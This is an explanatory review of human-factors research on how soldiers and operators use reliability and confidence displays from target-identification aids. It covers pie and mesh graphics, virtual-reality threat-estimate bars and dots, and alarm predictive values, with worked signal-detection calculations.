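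Jamieson, who led the Toronto group, told Motherboard that an aid does not have to be as good as a human soldier to be worth having. He suggested working on communicating its reliability instead of trying to make it perfect. The mine-hunting figures support him in principle, since a person who is right 84 percent of the time could reach about 90 percent with the help of a detector that is right 83 percent of the time. But the participants did not get that benefit, even when they were told the false alarm rate.

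### What one figure leaves out

Reliability is an average, so it can be correct overall but wrong everywhere a soldier uses the aid. Suppose soldiers are told that 80 percent of an aid's "unknown" reports are enemies. In one valley, where nearly every friend has a working transponder, 95 of 100 unknowns are enemies. In another, where many transponders have failed, 25 of 50 are. The 80 percent figure is correct for the two valleys combined, but too low for the first and too high for the second.

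With a sensitivity of 1.5 and equal costs for the two errors, a soldier who applies that figure perfectly will shoot 57 percent of the silent friends in each valley. In the second valley he will shoot about 14 of the 25, compared with about 6 if he had known the local figure of 50 percent. In the first valley he will spare about 4 enemies whom the local figure would have led him to shoot. Doing exactly what the briefing implied therefore leads him to misuse the aid in the second valley and underuse it in the first.

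A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish aids that make different mistakes. Both settings of the mine detector were 83 percent accurate, but a rectangle was better evidence at one setting and an empty image at the other. A user needs at least two numbers, the predictive value of each report the aid can make. Kogler's soldiers were told "60 percent" for an aid that was looking at an enemy 83 percent of the time when it reported "unknown."

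*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction in its questionnaire on whether an explanation of software satisfies its users. One item covers whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is, and another covers whether it lets the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to. A reliability figure given before a mission can show how accurate the aid is, but it doesn't help the user judge when to trust it, because the figure is the same for every target.

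The figure can also go out of date without any change in the equipment. Suppose a force of 100 friends, 25 of them with dead transponders, faces 100 enemies, so 80 percent of unknowns are enemies. Fifty allied soldiers who never had transponders then join the operation. The unknowns now include 75 friends, and the share of enemies drops to 57 percent. The aid works as it did before, so nothing on it would prompt the soldier to question the number he heard.

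Someone could brief the soldier again, but would need to know how many allies had arrived, where they were and what they carried. Even the initial reliability figure may be hard to get. Jamieson told Motherboard that people do not want to tell his group how reliable their systems are, because the information is sensitive. His group therefore tries to tell designers how effective an aid has to be before it helps a soldier. Bryant recommends building reliability information into the aid so that soldiers can refer to it during use.

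## Four display formats for identity and reliability

In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) moved reliability information from the briefing to the aid's own display. Hollands and Jamieson had worked on the Toronto disclosure experiment. Unlike a briefing, a display can change during the task. For example, the graphic could update when a soldier moves from an area where most friends have working transponders to one where many do not.

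The formats came from the same Canadian project. Bryant lists three suggestions for displaying reliability: a graphic that degrades and dims as reliability falls, a continuous proportion display, and a proportion display divided into segments. The project tested the first in the simulator as a random mesh and the second as a pie chart. It did not test the segmented display.

### The two-by-two design

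A soldier using the display needs to know what the aid reports about the target and how reliable that report is. Neyedli and colleagues varied whether a pie or a mesh showed reliability, and whether identity and reliability appeared in one graphic ("integrated") or two ("separated").

To picture the four formats, suppose that red stands for "unknown" and that 80 percent of unknowns are enemies.

| | Integrated | Separated |
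|---|---|---|
| Pie | A red pie, four-fifths full | A solid red mark, with a colourless pie, four-fifths full, beside it |
| Mesh | A red mesh with some of its pattern missing | A solid red mark, with a colourless mesh, partly missing, beside it |

If reliability dropped to 60 percent, the pie would lose a fifth of its circle and the mesh would become patchier and fainter. The solid red mark in the separated formats would not change.

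*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), an Australian defence review, divides displays of uncertainty into two kinds. Intrinsic displays change the look of the data, such as its texture, brightness or opacity, while extrinsic displays add something to it, such as an error bar or a chart. The integrated mesh is clearly intrinsic and the separated pie is clearly extrinsic. If only those two were compared, a difference between them could come from either the kind of graphic or its location. The other two formats make it possible to separate these effects.

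### Results in the simulator and with still scenes

In Experiment 1, participants used the displays while engaging targets in a simulated combat environment. In Experiment 2, they only briefly saw still scenes from the simulation. People in a moving simulation can often wait for a better look before shooting, but when they get only one short view, they have to divide it between the target and the display.

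Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated formats than with the separated ones. They were also better at telling enemies from friends (higher sensitivity) with the mesh than with the pie, although in Experiment 2 the effects on sensitivity appeared only at the lower levels of reliability. Bryant's summary, written two years before the paper, reports the same pattern for what seems to be the first of these experiments: the degrading graphic raised sensitivity, and integration improved reliance.

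Neyedli and colleagues recommend both the integrated format and the mesh. That is reasonable, but the two averages alone do not show that the integrated mesh is the best of the four formats. If integration helped a great deal with the pie and not at all with the mesh, the integrated formats would still do better on average. The two advantages are also on different measures, so a designer choosing between an integrated pie and a separated mesh would have to decide whether better-judged reliance or better discrimination matters more, which depends on how many errors each prevents.

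All of these comparisons are between formats, so they don't show how much any of the displays improves on a spoken figure or on an aid that shows no reliability.

### Why one graphic might improve reliance

The best criterion after a report depends on both the identity reported and the reliability of the report. Under the proximity compatibility principle, a rule in display design, information that a user has to combine should appear close together or in a single object. An integrated graphic shows identity and reliability in one object, so a soldier who checks whether the target is a friend can hardly avoid seeing how reliable the answer is.

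When identity and reliability appear in separate graphics, a user can read the identity and skip the reliability. He then treats every "unknown" alike, as he would if he knew only the aid's average reliability. This would explain why integrating the two improved reliance. If users of the separated formats had read both graphics, they would have had less time to look at the target, and their sensitivity would probably have suffered. Nobody directly measured whether users skipped the second graphic, but skipping it fits the reported results better than taking time to read both.

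In an integrated format, the same mark shows both identity and reliability, so a mesh that fades as reliability falls also makes the identity harder to read. A separated format avoids this problem. A very faint mesh could look like no response at all, and the user would then lose the acknowledgement that the project's earlier work had called for. A designer could set a minimum brightness, but that would leave a smaller range of brightness for showing differences in reliability.

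### Why a degraded image might convey doubt without arithmetic

A pie chart shows a proportion accurately, but the soldier needs a cutoff, and the cutoff does not change at the same rate as the proportion. The table again assumes that d′ is 1.5 and that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

| Enemies among unknowns | Angle of pie filled | Best β | Best cutoff, in standard deviations below the midpoint |
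|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 216° | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 85% | 306° | 0.18 | 1.16 |
| 95% | 342° | 0.05 | 1.96 |

Going from 50 to 60 percent adds 36 degrees to the pie, as does going from 85 to 95 percent, but the cutoff should move three times as far in the second case. Someone who adjusts their readiness to shoot in proportion to the filled area will adjust too little near the top of the scale. The untested segmented display would have made this worse. With five equal segments, the last one would cover 80 to 100 percent, where the best β falls from 0.25 to zero.

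A mesh looks like a poor picture, which people already treat as weak evidence, and it doesn't prompt them to read off a percentage. A designer can also choose how much of the pattern disappears at each reliability level, so the mesh could change most where the cutoff should change most. A pie can't be adjusted this way because it has to be filled to the true proportion.

That freedom also makes the display vague. A soldier can compare a patchy mesh only with his memory of other meshes, so he may not notice a change from 80 to 67 percent. He may also misread the patchiness. Chung and Wark list 11 types of uncertainty, including how old a piece of information is and how precisely it gives a position, and suggest degraded icons as one way to show several at once. A soldier who thought the mesh meant a weak signal might query the target again, which would not change the share of unknowns who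 are enemies.

### Whether participants understood the mesh or looked past it

The mesh may have raised sensitivity because participants understood what it meant, or because it drew less of their attention away from the target. Designers should make the mesh easier to see in the first case, but not in the second.

At any one level of reliability, the display looks the same for every target the aid reports as "unknown", so it contains no information about which of them are friends and which are enemies. A soldier who understands the display perfectly can use it to decide where to put his cutoff, but that understanding cannot by itself move the two bell curves apart. If the mesh raised d′ among these targets, participants must either have seen the targets better or applied their cutoffs more consistently.

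Either could produce a sizeable difference. If evidence about a target builds up evenly while the soldier looks at it, d′ grows with the square root of viewing time. A participant who would have a d′ of 1.5 with his eyes on the target throughout would then drop to 1.2 if the display took 36 percent of his viewing time. If he instead never looked away but was unsure what the display implied, his cutoff might vary from one target to the next. His measured sensitivity would then be d′ / √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the cutoff, so an s of 0.75 would also lower his d′ from 1.5 to 1.2. Researchers could not tell the two cases apart from hit and false alarm rates alone.

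If the scores include targets that the aid identified as friends, soldiers can also raise d′ by holding fire on those targets, without having to tell friend from enemy by sight. A format could therefore raise d′ by leading soldiers to heed the "friend" report more consistently.

The reliance results somewhat favor an explanation based on attention. If participants had understood the mesh better than the pie, their response bias should have been closer to optimal, but the reported improvement in reliance came from integration. Chung and Wark describe a result that also fits this explanation, though it comes from a target identification task that did not compare a mesh with a pie. People did worse with an uncertainty symbol and a written confidence value than with the symbol alone, which the reviewers suggest may reflect information overload.

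Experiment 2 cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they all predict a larger effect at low reliability. A mesh is faintest when reliability is low, so it should distract least then, while a pie remains a complete and conspicuous circle. But a patchy mesh might also prompt people who understand it to study the target more carefully at the same low levels.

Looking carefully also helps more when the aid is less reliable. If 60 percent of unknowns are enemies, an ideal shooter with a d′ of 1.5 makes about 22 errors per 100 unknowns, compared with 26 for one with a d′ of 1.2. If 95 percent are enemies, both make about 5. Participants with a highly reliable aid therefore had little reason to examine the target closely, whichever graphic they used. Performance is also harder to measure at high reliability, because at 95 percent only 5 of 100 unknowns are friends, and one extra shot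 at a friend raises the false alarm rate by 20 percentage points. The mesh may have had an advantage at high reliability that the experiment could not detect.

Eye tracking would help to separate the explanations by showing how long people looked at each graphic. Testing a mesh that became brighter and denser as reliability *fell* would also help. If participants learned that code and kept their advantage, understanding would be the better explanation. If the advantage moved to the high reliability levels, where the reversed mesh is faint, distraction would be the better explanation.

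### Pilots with a continuously updated confidence display

This research took the idea of showing a system's changing confidence from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence in its own performance. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

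This comparison fills a gap in the work on display formats because one group had the fixed figure that a briefing would supply. It is good evidence that a changing estimate can be more useful than an average. But part of the benefit may depend on the chance to correct a mistake. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can see how the aircraft behaves and try something else, and a drop in the aid's confidence gives him a reason to do so early. A rifleman cannot reverse a shot, so the display has to help him before his first response, within the few seconds that a target is in view.

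The two studies also displayed different information. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw the system's confidence in its current performance, which is close to per-target confidence. An interrogator's display could at most show the share of unknowns who are enemies under present conditions. With AiTR software, designers can display an estimate for each target, and they face the same choice of graphic. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024), for example, soldiers saw bars and dots.

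### What a fielded display would need

The researchers simulated the aid in the format experiments and set its reliability, so the value shown by each pie or mesh was correct. In the field, someone would have to keep that value up to date, or the display would be based on a guess.

The more a display influences soldiers, the more harm it does when the figure it shows is wrong. Suppose it shows that 90 percent of unknowns are enemies when only 60 percent are. Under the assumptions used above, a soldier who follows it exactly will shoot about 31 of the 40 friends among 100 unknowns, compared with 13 if the display were right. He will also hit about 8 more enemies.

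The experiments also do not show how well the formats would work for a busy soldier. The researchers compared types of graphic and their arrangement using still scenes shown briefly, which limited the time for a decision but did not add a second task. Chung and Wark report that displays of uncertainty have improved decisions on relatively easy tasks but not on harder ones, so a format that helps in a simple shooting task may not help a soldier on patrol who also has to answer a radio and follow a map.

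Asking soldiers which format they prefer would be a poor substitute for testing the formats. Chung and Wark note that people do not necessarily make their best decisions with the displays of uncertainty they prefer. Bryant similarly warns that engineers' wrong assumptions about how people think can make a device counterproductive even when it works as designed.

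## Soldiers shown a changing threat estimate in virtual reality

The pies and meshes in the format experiments showed the same reliability for every "unknown" received under the same conditions. AiTR software can instead estimate how likely each figure is to be an enemy and update that estimate as the figure comes closer. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested two displays of this estimate on active-duty US soldiers. Neither display clearly changed the number of mistakes soldiers made, but both may have led them to mistake distant friends for enemies more often.

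### The task and the three displays

The soldiers wore virtual reality headsets and guarded one end of a street. On each trial, a single figure in uniform walked briskly toward them from 50 or 75 metres away, and they had to identify it as friendly or enemy from its camouflage. The researchers had blended a friendly pattern with an enemy one, and the stronger pattern determined the correct answer. At 100 percent clarity the figure wore only one pattern, at 65 percent it wore a mixture, and at 51 percent the mixture was almost even. The soldiers also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings and report any civilian who appeared there.

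A simulated box surrounded the approaching figure in every trial. Each soldier completed one block of trials with the box alone, one with a horizontal bar above the box, and one with a row of ten dots above it. The order varied between soldiers. The bar and the dots showed an estimate that ran from 0, certainly friendly, to 100, certainly enemy. An estimate of 75 filled three-quarters of the bar. It filled eight of the ten dots, because the software rounded the dots to the nearest ten. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure advanced.

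The box alone did not indicate whether the figure was a friend or an enemy. In an earlier experiment with almost the same task, soldiers told friend from enemy about equally well with and without such a box (Gardony, Okano and colleagues, 2022, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*). The box alone is therefore a fair baseline for measuring the effect of adding an estimate. But no condition in the later experiment gave soldiers a plain "friend" or "enemy" label, so it cannot show whether displaying the software's uncertainty is better than hiding it.

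Thirty-six soldiers took part. The researchers excluded four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They then used the headset's eye tracker to remove 16 blocks in which a soldier seemed drowsy, which eliminated three more people and left 29.

### Why the researchers expected the dots to work best

Both displays were adapted from the *hypothetical outcome plot*, which shows uncertainty through animation. The software draws one possible value at random from a distribution, shows it briefly, and then draws another. Viewers can see how widely the values vary without interpreting an error bar.

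In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested the idea on 288 online workers. In one task, they estimated how often the concentration of one chemical in seawater would exceed that of another. The workers' answers were off by an average of 9 to 13 percentage points with the animation and 35 to 63 points with static plots. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) used a task closer to the soldiers', in which people chose between two explanations of noisy data. Participants could tell a growing job market from a flat one on weaker evidence with animated plots than with error bars.

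The dots added *frequency framing*, which expresses a probability as a count, such as 8 out of 10 instead of 80 percent. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that people understand counts better than percentages, especially people who are less comfortable with numbers. The researchers therefore predicted that both displays would reduce errors and that the dots would do best.

The earlier results support this prediction less strongly than they might seem to, because the large gains Hullman and colleagues found came from comparing two or three quantities, and a threat estimate is a single quantity. For single quantities, people usually did about equally well with animated and static plots. The animation was clearly worse for judging the average of a widely varying quantity, with a typical error of 9.6 units against 2.1 for error bars.

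The soldiers also had far less time to read their displays. Each frame in that experiment lasted 400 milliseconds, long enough for silent counting, and a typical viewer saw 89 frames per question, or about 36 seconds of animation. The soldiers' displays changed every 100 milliseconds, and they answered in 3.3 seconds on average. In *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of perception research that people can take in the average of a rapidly changing display but can easily count only about four objects. The soldiers probably read the ten flickering dots much as they read the bar, by how far the filled part extended. Jiang, Matuk and colleagues also advise against giving viewers a simultaneous task elsewhere in the scene, but the soldiers had to watch windows while reading their displays.

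Frequency displays can also affect judgement in ways unrelated to accuracy. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) compared rows of icons with the same frequencies written as numbers and reported that the icons can change how large a risk seems.

It is also unclear how a soldier should use the flicker. Suppose one bar stays at 75 percent and another swings evenly between 50 and 100. If the swings represent equally plausible estimates, the figure has a 75 percent chance of being an enemy in both cases, and a soldier who must decide at once should treat the two bars alike. The swings matter only to someone who can wait for a better estimate. Gardony and colleagues encouraged soldiers not to wait by displaying a running score and ending about one trial in 200 early, when the enemy fired or the friend vanished.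 The soldiers answered almost five times as fast as participants in the 2022 experiment, who took 15.7 seconds on average.

### Errors by camouflage and distance

The soldiers made more errors when the camouflage was less clear. Their error rate was 0.48 for the 51 percent mixtures, 0.30 for the 65 percent mixtures and 0.27 for the unmixed patterns. The error rate was also higher for figures that started far away (0.40) than for those that started near (0.30), with a 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.14 for the difference.

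The soldiers' haste led them to misjudge figures four times as often as those in the 2022 experiment, who misjudged 6.6 percent of the figures in unmixed patterns. An aid could have prevented many of these errors, yet Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that the display condition affected errors. With about 1,900 judgements divided among three conditions, they could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points, but probably not a much larger one.

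The lack of improvement is more striking for the 51 percent mixtures, because soldiers who judged these figures by eye were practically guessing and had good reason to follow the estimate. If the estimate had been right 70 percent of the time, always following it would have cut their error rate to 30 percent. The actual rate of 0.48 is an average over all three conditions, so if soldiers were wrong half the time with the box alone, they were still wrong about 47 percent of the time with the displays. Either they largely ignored the estimate for these figures or it was nearly useless. The researchers do not report how often the estimate was right, so the results do not show which explanation is correct.

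### Caution about calling a figure an enemy

The paper's main finding concerns figures with unmixed patterns. Soldiers called only 34 percent of these figures enemies, although half were, and their "enemy" calls were more often correct than their "friend" calls. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as caution learned in training, where soldiers are taught to avoid friendly fire. The caution appeared in all three conditions for figures that started near, but for those that started far away it appeared only with the box alone, not with the bar or the dots. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust their own eyes when they can see well and rely more on the estimate when they can't.

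Training may not be the whole explanation. In the 2022 experiment, soldiers called 58 percent of all figures enemies, and with the mixed patterns they mistook friends for enemies more often than the reverse. They leaned toward "friend" only with the unmixed patterns. A general habit of avoiding friendly fire should have made them cautious about ambiguous figures too.

The paper gives the share of "enemy" calls that were wrong and the share of "friend" calls that were wrong. A commander would want to know something else, namely what proportion of friends the soldiers called enemies. If half of the figures were enemies, those proportions follow from the published ones. Take the distant figures with the box alone, where 18 percent of "enemy" calls and 38 percent of "friend" calls were wrong. If soldiers called a share *q* of the figures enemies, the real enemies consist of the correct "enemy"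 calls and the wrong "friend" calls:

0.82*q* + 0.38(1 − *q*) = 0.5

This gives a *q* of 0.27, so out of 100 figures, soldiers would identify 27 as enemies. About 5 of those 27 would be friends. Since 50 of the 100 figures are friends, soldiers mistook about 10 percent of friends for enemies. The table applies the same calculation to every condition.

| Start and display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friend" calls that were wrong | Friends called enemies (calculated) | Enemies called friends (calculated) |
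|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, box alone | 18% | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% | 29% | 42% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Near, box alone | 10% | 34% | 6% | 49% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% | 3% | 38% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% | 7% | 34% |

The calculation implies that soldiers called 36 percent of these figures enemies on average, close to the 34 percent the researchers observed.

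On these estimates, the loss of caution the paper describes means that soldiers using the bar mistook three or four times as many distant friends for enemies. They mistook 29 more of every 100 friends for enemies and missed 16 fewer of every 100 enemies. The added mistakes would outweigh the avoided ones even if both kinds were equally serious.

The bar and the dots seem to have made soldiers worse at telling distant friends from distant enemies, as well as readier to say "enemy". The rates for distant figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 with the box alone, but only about 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.2, soldiers who relaxed their criterion enough to identify 61 percent of enemies, as they did with the bar, would have called about 19 percent of friends enemies instead of 39 percent.

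One possible reason is that soldiers looked at the display when they needed to look at the camouflage. Another is that they used the estimate too early. In the earlier experiment, a figure took about 16 seconds to cover 50 metres. At that pace, a figure that started 75 metres away would still have been about 65 metres away when a soldier answered after 3.3 seconds, and the estimate was least accurate at that distance. The results for near figures fit this explanation. By calculation, soldiers misjudged 20 or 21 percent of all near figures with the displays, compared with 27 percent with the box alone.

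### How firm the finding is

These comparisons rest on very few judgements. If each block had 24 figures, as in the 2022 experiment, only two were distant friends in the unmixed pattern. With about 27 usable blocks, each condition had roughly 53 such friends. At the calculated rates, soldiers would have called about 5 of them enemies with the box alone, 15 with the dots and 21 with the bar.

The published 95 percent intervals are wide. For "enemy" calls about distant figures, the error rate has an interval of 0.06 to 0.34 with the box alone and an overlapping interval of 0.20 to 0.47 with the dots. The interval given for the bar, 0.01 to 0.22, must be a mistake, because it doesn't contain the estimate of 0.39. The same interval appears in the row for near figures with the box alone, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong place. The estimate is probably correct, because the paper reports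 a difference of 0.00 between the error rates for "enemy" and "friend" calls with the bar, as expected if both rates were 0.39.

Gardony and colleagues measure caution by this difference between the two error rates. For distant figures with the box alone, it was −0.19, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.01, so even the caution that the displays supposedly removed is slightly uncertain. With each display the difference was close to zero, but a clear bias in one condition and not in another does not establish that the two conditions differ. The paper reports no direct comparison. An approximate one, which treats the published intervals as independent, puts the change from the box to the bar at 0.19, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.46, which is consistent with either a large loss of caution or no loss.

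### Whether soldiers relied on the estimate by the right amount

The soldiers may have relied more on the estimate for distant figures, and an ideal user might do the same. The best cutoff moves by ln β / d′, so a given estimate should move it further when the soldier sees less well. If both kinds of error are equally serious, an estimate of 75 percent gives a β of 0.33, which moves the cutoff by 0.7 standard deviations if d′ is 1.5 and by 1.1 if d′ is 1. These values assume that the estimate is accurate and that the soldier's own impression adds independent evidence.

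But the estimate was also less accurate for distant figures, which is a reason to rely on it less. A display that reflected this uncertainty would stay near the middle of the scale until the evidence improved. If it showed more confidence than the evidence justified, soldiers would rely on it too much.

Gardony and colleagues could have checked whether soldiers relied on the estimate appropriately by comparing each decision with what the display showed at that moment. They report neither this comparison nor the accuracy of the estimate at each level, so greater reliance could have been too much, too little or about right.

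The experiment also does not show how the displays would perform under different workloads, because the soldiers had to watch the windows in every condition. The paper gives no results for spotting the civilian, which might have shown whether the bar and dots drew attention away from the windows. A coding error added a variable delay of about a second to the recorded response times for distant figures, and the researchers left response times out of their analysis. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the displays helped soldiers decide faster, although speed is one of the main benefits the researchers expect from AiTR.

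Soldiers might use such displays better with more training. In the 2022 experiment, they had only five practice trials before each condition. Files and colleagues (2024), in *Practice with uncertainty integration improves performance on a qualitatively different task*, found that practice with displays of uncertainty improved people's later performance on a different task, even with a type of display they had not practised on. In the second task, a summary of the uncertainty generally worked at least as well as an ensemble of possible outcomes, which is another reason to test a steady bar against the flickering one.

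Gardony and colleagues do not appear to have published a follow-up test of their finding. More recent research on reliance has studied explanations instead of confidence displays. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system used in targeting. The personnel were reluctant to follow the system's advice, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, and explanations of the advice reduced their reluctance. The abstract also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but it includes no figures on whether personnel became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

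## Which probability to show an operator who has a second task

An operator with a second task has to decide when to look at a target and when to continue the other task. The soldiers in the virtual reality experiment had a second task in every condition, so research on alarms is a better guide to how being busy affects the use of likelihood information. The alarm research also compares different ways of stating how good the same aid is.

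### One alarm, two figures

Suppose 10 of 100 targets are hostile and an aid correctly identifies 90 percent of the enemies and 90 percent of the friends. It flags 9 of the 10 enemies, but also 9 of the 90 friends. The aid is right about 90 of the 100 targets, yet only half of the 18 it flags are enemies. A display could therefore accurately label the same alarm "90 percent reliable" or "50 percent likely to be hostile." The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence, because 81 of the 82 unflagged targets are friends.

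An operator who knows both predictive values, 50 percent for an alarm and 99 percent for silence, can see that alarms often need a second look and silences rarely do.

The gap widens as enemies become rarer. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of dangerous bags and 95 percent of harmless ones. If one bag in 100 is dangerous, only 16 percent of the detector's alarms are real.

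### The Michigan experiment

Du and colleagues gave 60 university students two tasks that they could not do at the same time. In one, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which represented controlling a swarm of drones. In the other, they searched four photographs from the drones for a person, who counted as a threat. They did not have to tell friends from enemies. Each trial lasted ten seconds. Participants could see either the tracking screen or the photographs, and switching took half a second.

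A simulated detector helped with the photographs. When it reported a threat, a red alert appeared on the tracking screen and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Otherwise it stayed silent. Participants could act on the detector's report at once or switch to the photographs to check it. A threat was present in 30 percent of trials. Everyone completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. After each trial, they found out whether they had been right.

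The researchers divided the participants into three groups and gave each a different kind of figure for the same two detectors. Participants practised calculating their figure from an example until they got it right, and the figure stayed on the screen throughout the task.

| Group | What the figure measured | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | All reports that were right | 74% | 90% |
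| Predictive values | Alarms that were right; silences that were right | 54%; 92% | 78%; 97% |
| Detection rates | Threats it flagged; threat-free trials on which it stayed silent | 87%; 69% | 93%; 89% |

The choice of figure mainly affected what participants did when the detector was silent.

| | Overall | Predictive values | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector** | | | |
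| Silences left unchecked | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Alarms reported without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Threat decisions that were right | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Tracking score, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| **More reliable detector** | | | |
| Silences left unchecked | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Alarms reported without checking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Threat decisions that were right | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Tracking score, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

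Participants who knew the predictive values relied on silence significantly more than either other group. The detection-rate group checked silences most often, had the lowest tracking scores and earned significantly fewer total points than either other group. The overall and predictive-value groups did not differ significantly in total points. The kind of probability shown did not significantly affect trust, how often participants followed alarms or how accurately they detected threats.

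The better figures helped people decide when to stop looking for threats, which improved their performance on the other task but did not help them find more threats. An experiment that scored only the aided task would have missed this benefit. Du and colleagues note that the result agrees with *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, in which Wiczorek and Manzey compared ordinary alarms with alarms graded by likelihood.

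The detection-rate group could have worked out the predictive values only by combining their figures with the proportion of trials that contained a threat, which the researchers did not disclose. Some may instead have read the 69 percent as the chance that silence was right, which was actually 92 percent. That can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also behaved differently with the more reliable detector. The overall group saw "90 percent" and left 80 percent of silences unchecked, while the detection-rate group saw 89 percent for threat-free trials and left only 60 percent unchecked. The paper does not report that difference as significant. Having to think about two conditional percentages may itself have made people cautious.

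Every group saw a figure, so the experiment shows that some figures are better than others but not that any is better than none. Participants also got feedback on every trial, so a group that learned the detector's reliability from feedback alone might have done just as well.

### How often an operator should check

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance. They argue that if silence is right 92 percent of the time, an operator should check about 8 percent of silences. But the operator doesn't know which 8 percent to check.

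Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this pattern *probability matching* and explain why it is not the rational strategy. Suppose 70 percent of an aid's alarms are real, the operator can't check them and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. An operator who acts on every alarm is right 70 percent of the time, while one who acts on a random 70 percent of them is right only 58 percent of the time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of participants matched. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, however, 35 of the 56 participants responded to nearly all alarms or to almost none.

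When operators can check the detector's silences, the best policy depends on how many points they lose by checking. In a pilot test for the Michigan experiment, people who had to search the photographs as well as track lost an average of 3.7 tracking points per trial. With the less reliable detector, 2 of every 26 silences hid a threat, and detecting a threat earned at most 5 points. Checking a silence therefore gained at most about 0.4 points on average and lost about 3.7. To maximize their points, participants should have left every silence unchecked, rather than 92 percent of them. The predictive-value group still came closest to the ideal, but it checked too often.

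The same is true of alarms. Eleven of the less reliable detector's 24 alarms were false, so a check could save at most 2.3 points on average, which is still less than participants lost by checking. A participant who never looked at the photographs, tracked as well as the pilot group did without them and reported each alarm within a second would have scored about 12.4 points per trial with this detector. The predictive-value group averaged 11.0. Participants said they found the tracking boring and preferred to check the photographs.

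Nobody would want a soldier to follow that policy, because missing an enemy is far worse than losing five points. But his calculation has the same form. If the aid misses an enemy in one of every 13 silences, a check is worthwhile when missing an enemy is more than 13 times as bad as the interruption. To make that comparison, he needs to know the predictive value of silence, which neither the overall figure nor the detection rates provide.

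### Why some likelihood information made no difference

Du and colleagues ran their experiment because earlier results conflicted. Likelihood information improved reliance in the Toronto disclosure experiment and the study of pilots in icing conditions. It also did so in a 2016 experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, in which participants supervised four drones whose software labelled targets as enemy or friendly. Participants who knew the software's overall accuracy used a more appropriate strategy and performed better.

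Other studies found no benefit. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave participants three simultaneous tasks (tracking, managing fuel and watching gauges that usually corrected themselves) and told them that the automation caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the gauge faults. According to Du and colleagues, there was no sign that this improved trust or performance compared with an earlier study in which participants did not know the automation's reliability. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) had people look for targets in simulated sonar returns, with rings on the display showing how likely a return was to be a target. The rings did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

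Du and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the studies disclosed different kinds of figures. That explanation fits the study by Bagheri and Jamieson, who disclosed a detection rate, but not the one by Fletcher and colleagues, whose rings showed something close to a predictive value.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also got a null result but propose a different explanation. Their 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75 percent of the time. For about half of the students, the advice came with a statement that the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers explained meant 90 or 60 percent. Students had up to 25 seconds per mission and no other task.

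The confidence statements had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students used them. When the stated confidence was moderate rather than high, they rejected more of the software's wrong advice (74 percent against 64), but they also accepted a little less of its correct advice (87 percent against 91) and took longer to decide (12.0 seconds against 10.3). The gains on some missions offset the losses on others.

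Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the studies of graded alarms that found a benefit gave people a second task. They suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they seem to have less time to verify advice. But Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had three tasks and still did not benefit, though the figure they received was hard to use.

The small size of the possible benefit is probably just as important. In training, without the software, the students were right about 83 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the software's, perfectly combining their own ability with advice that was right 75 percent of the time would have made them right on 86.4 percent of missions. Perfect use of the confidence statements would have raised that to 88.0 percent, and a gain of less than two percentage points is easy to miss in an experiment. The students were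 right about 85 percent of the time with the statements and 84 percent without them.

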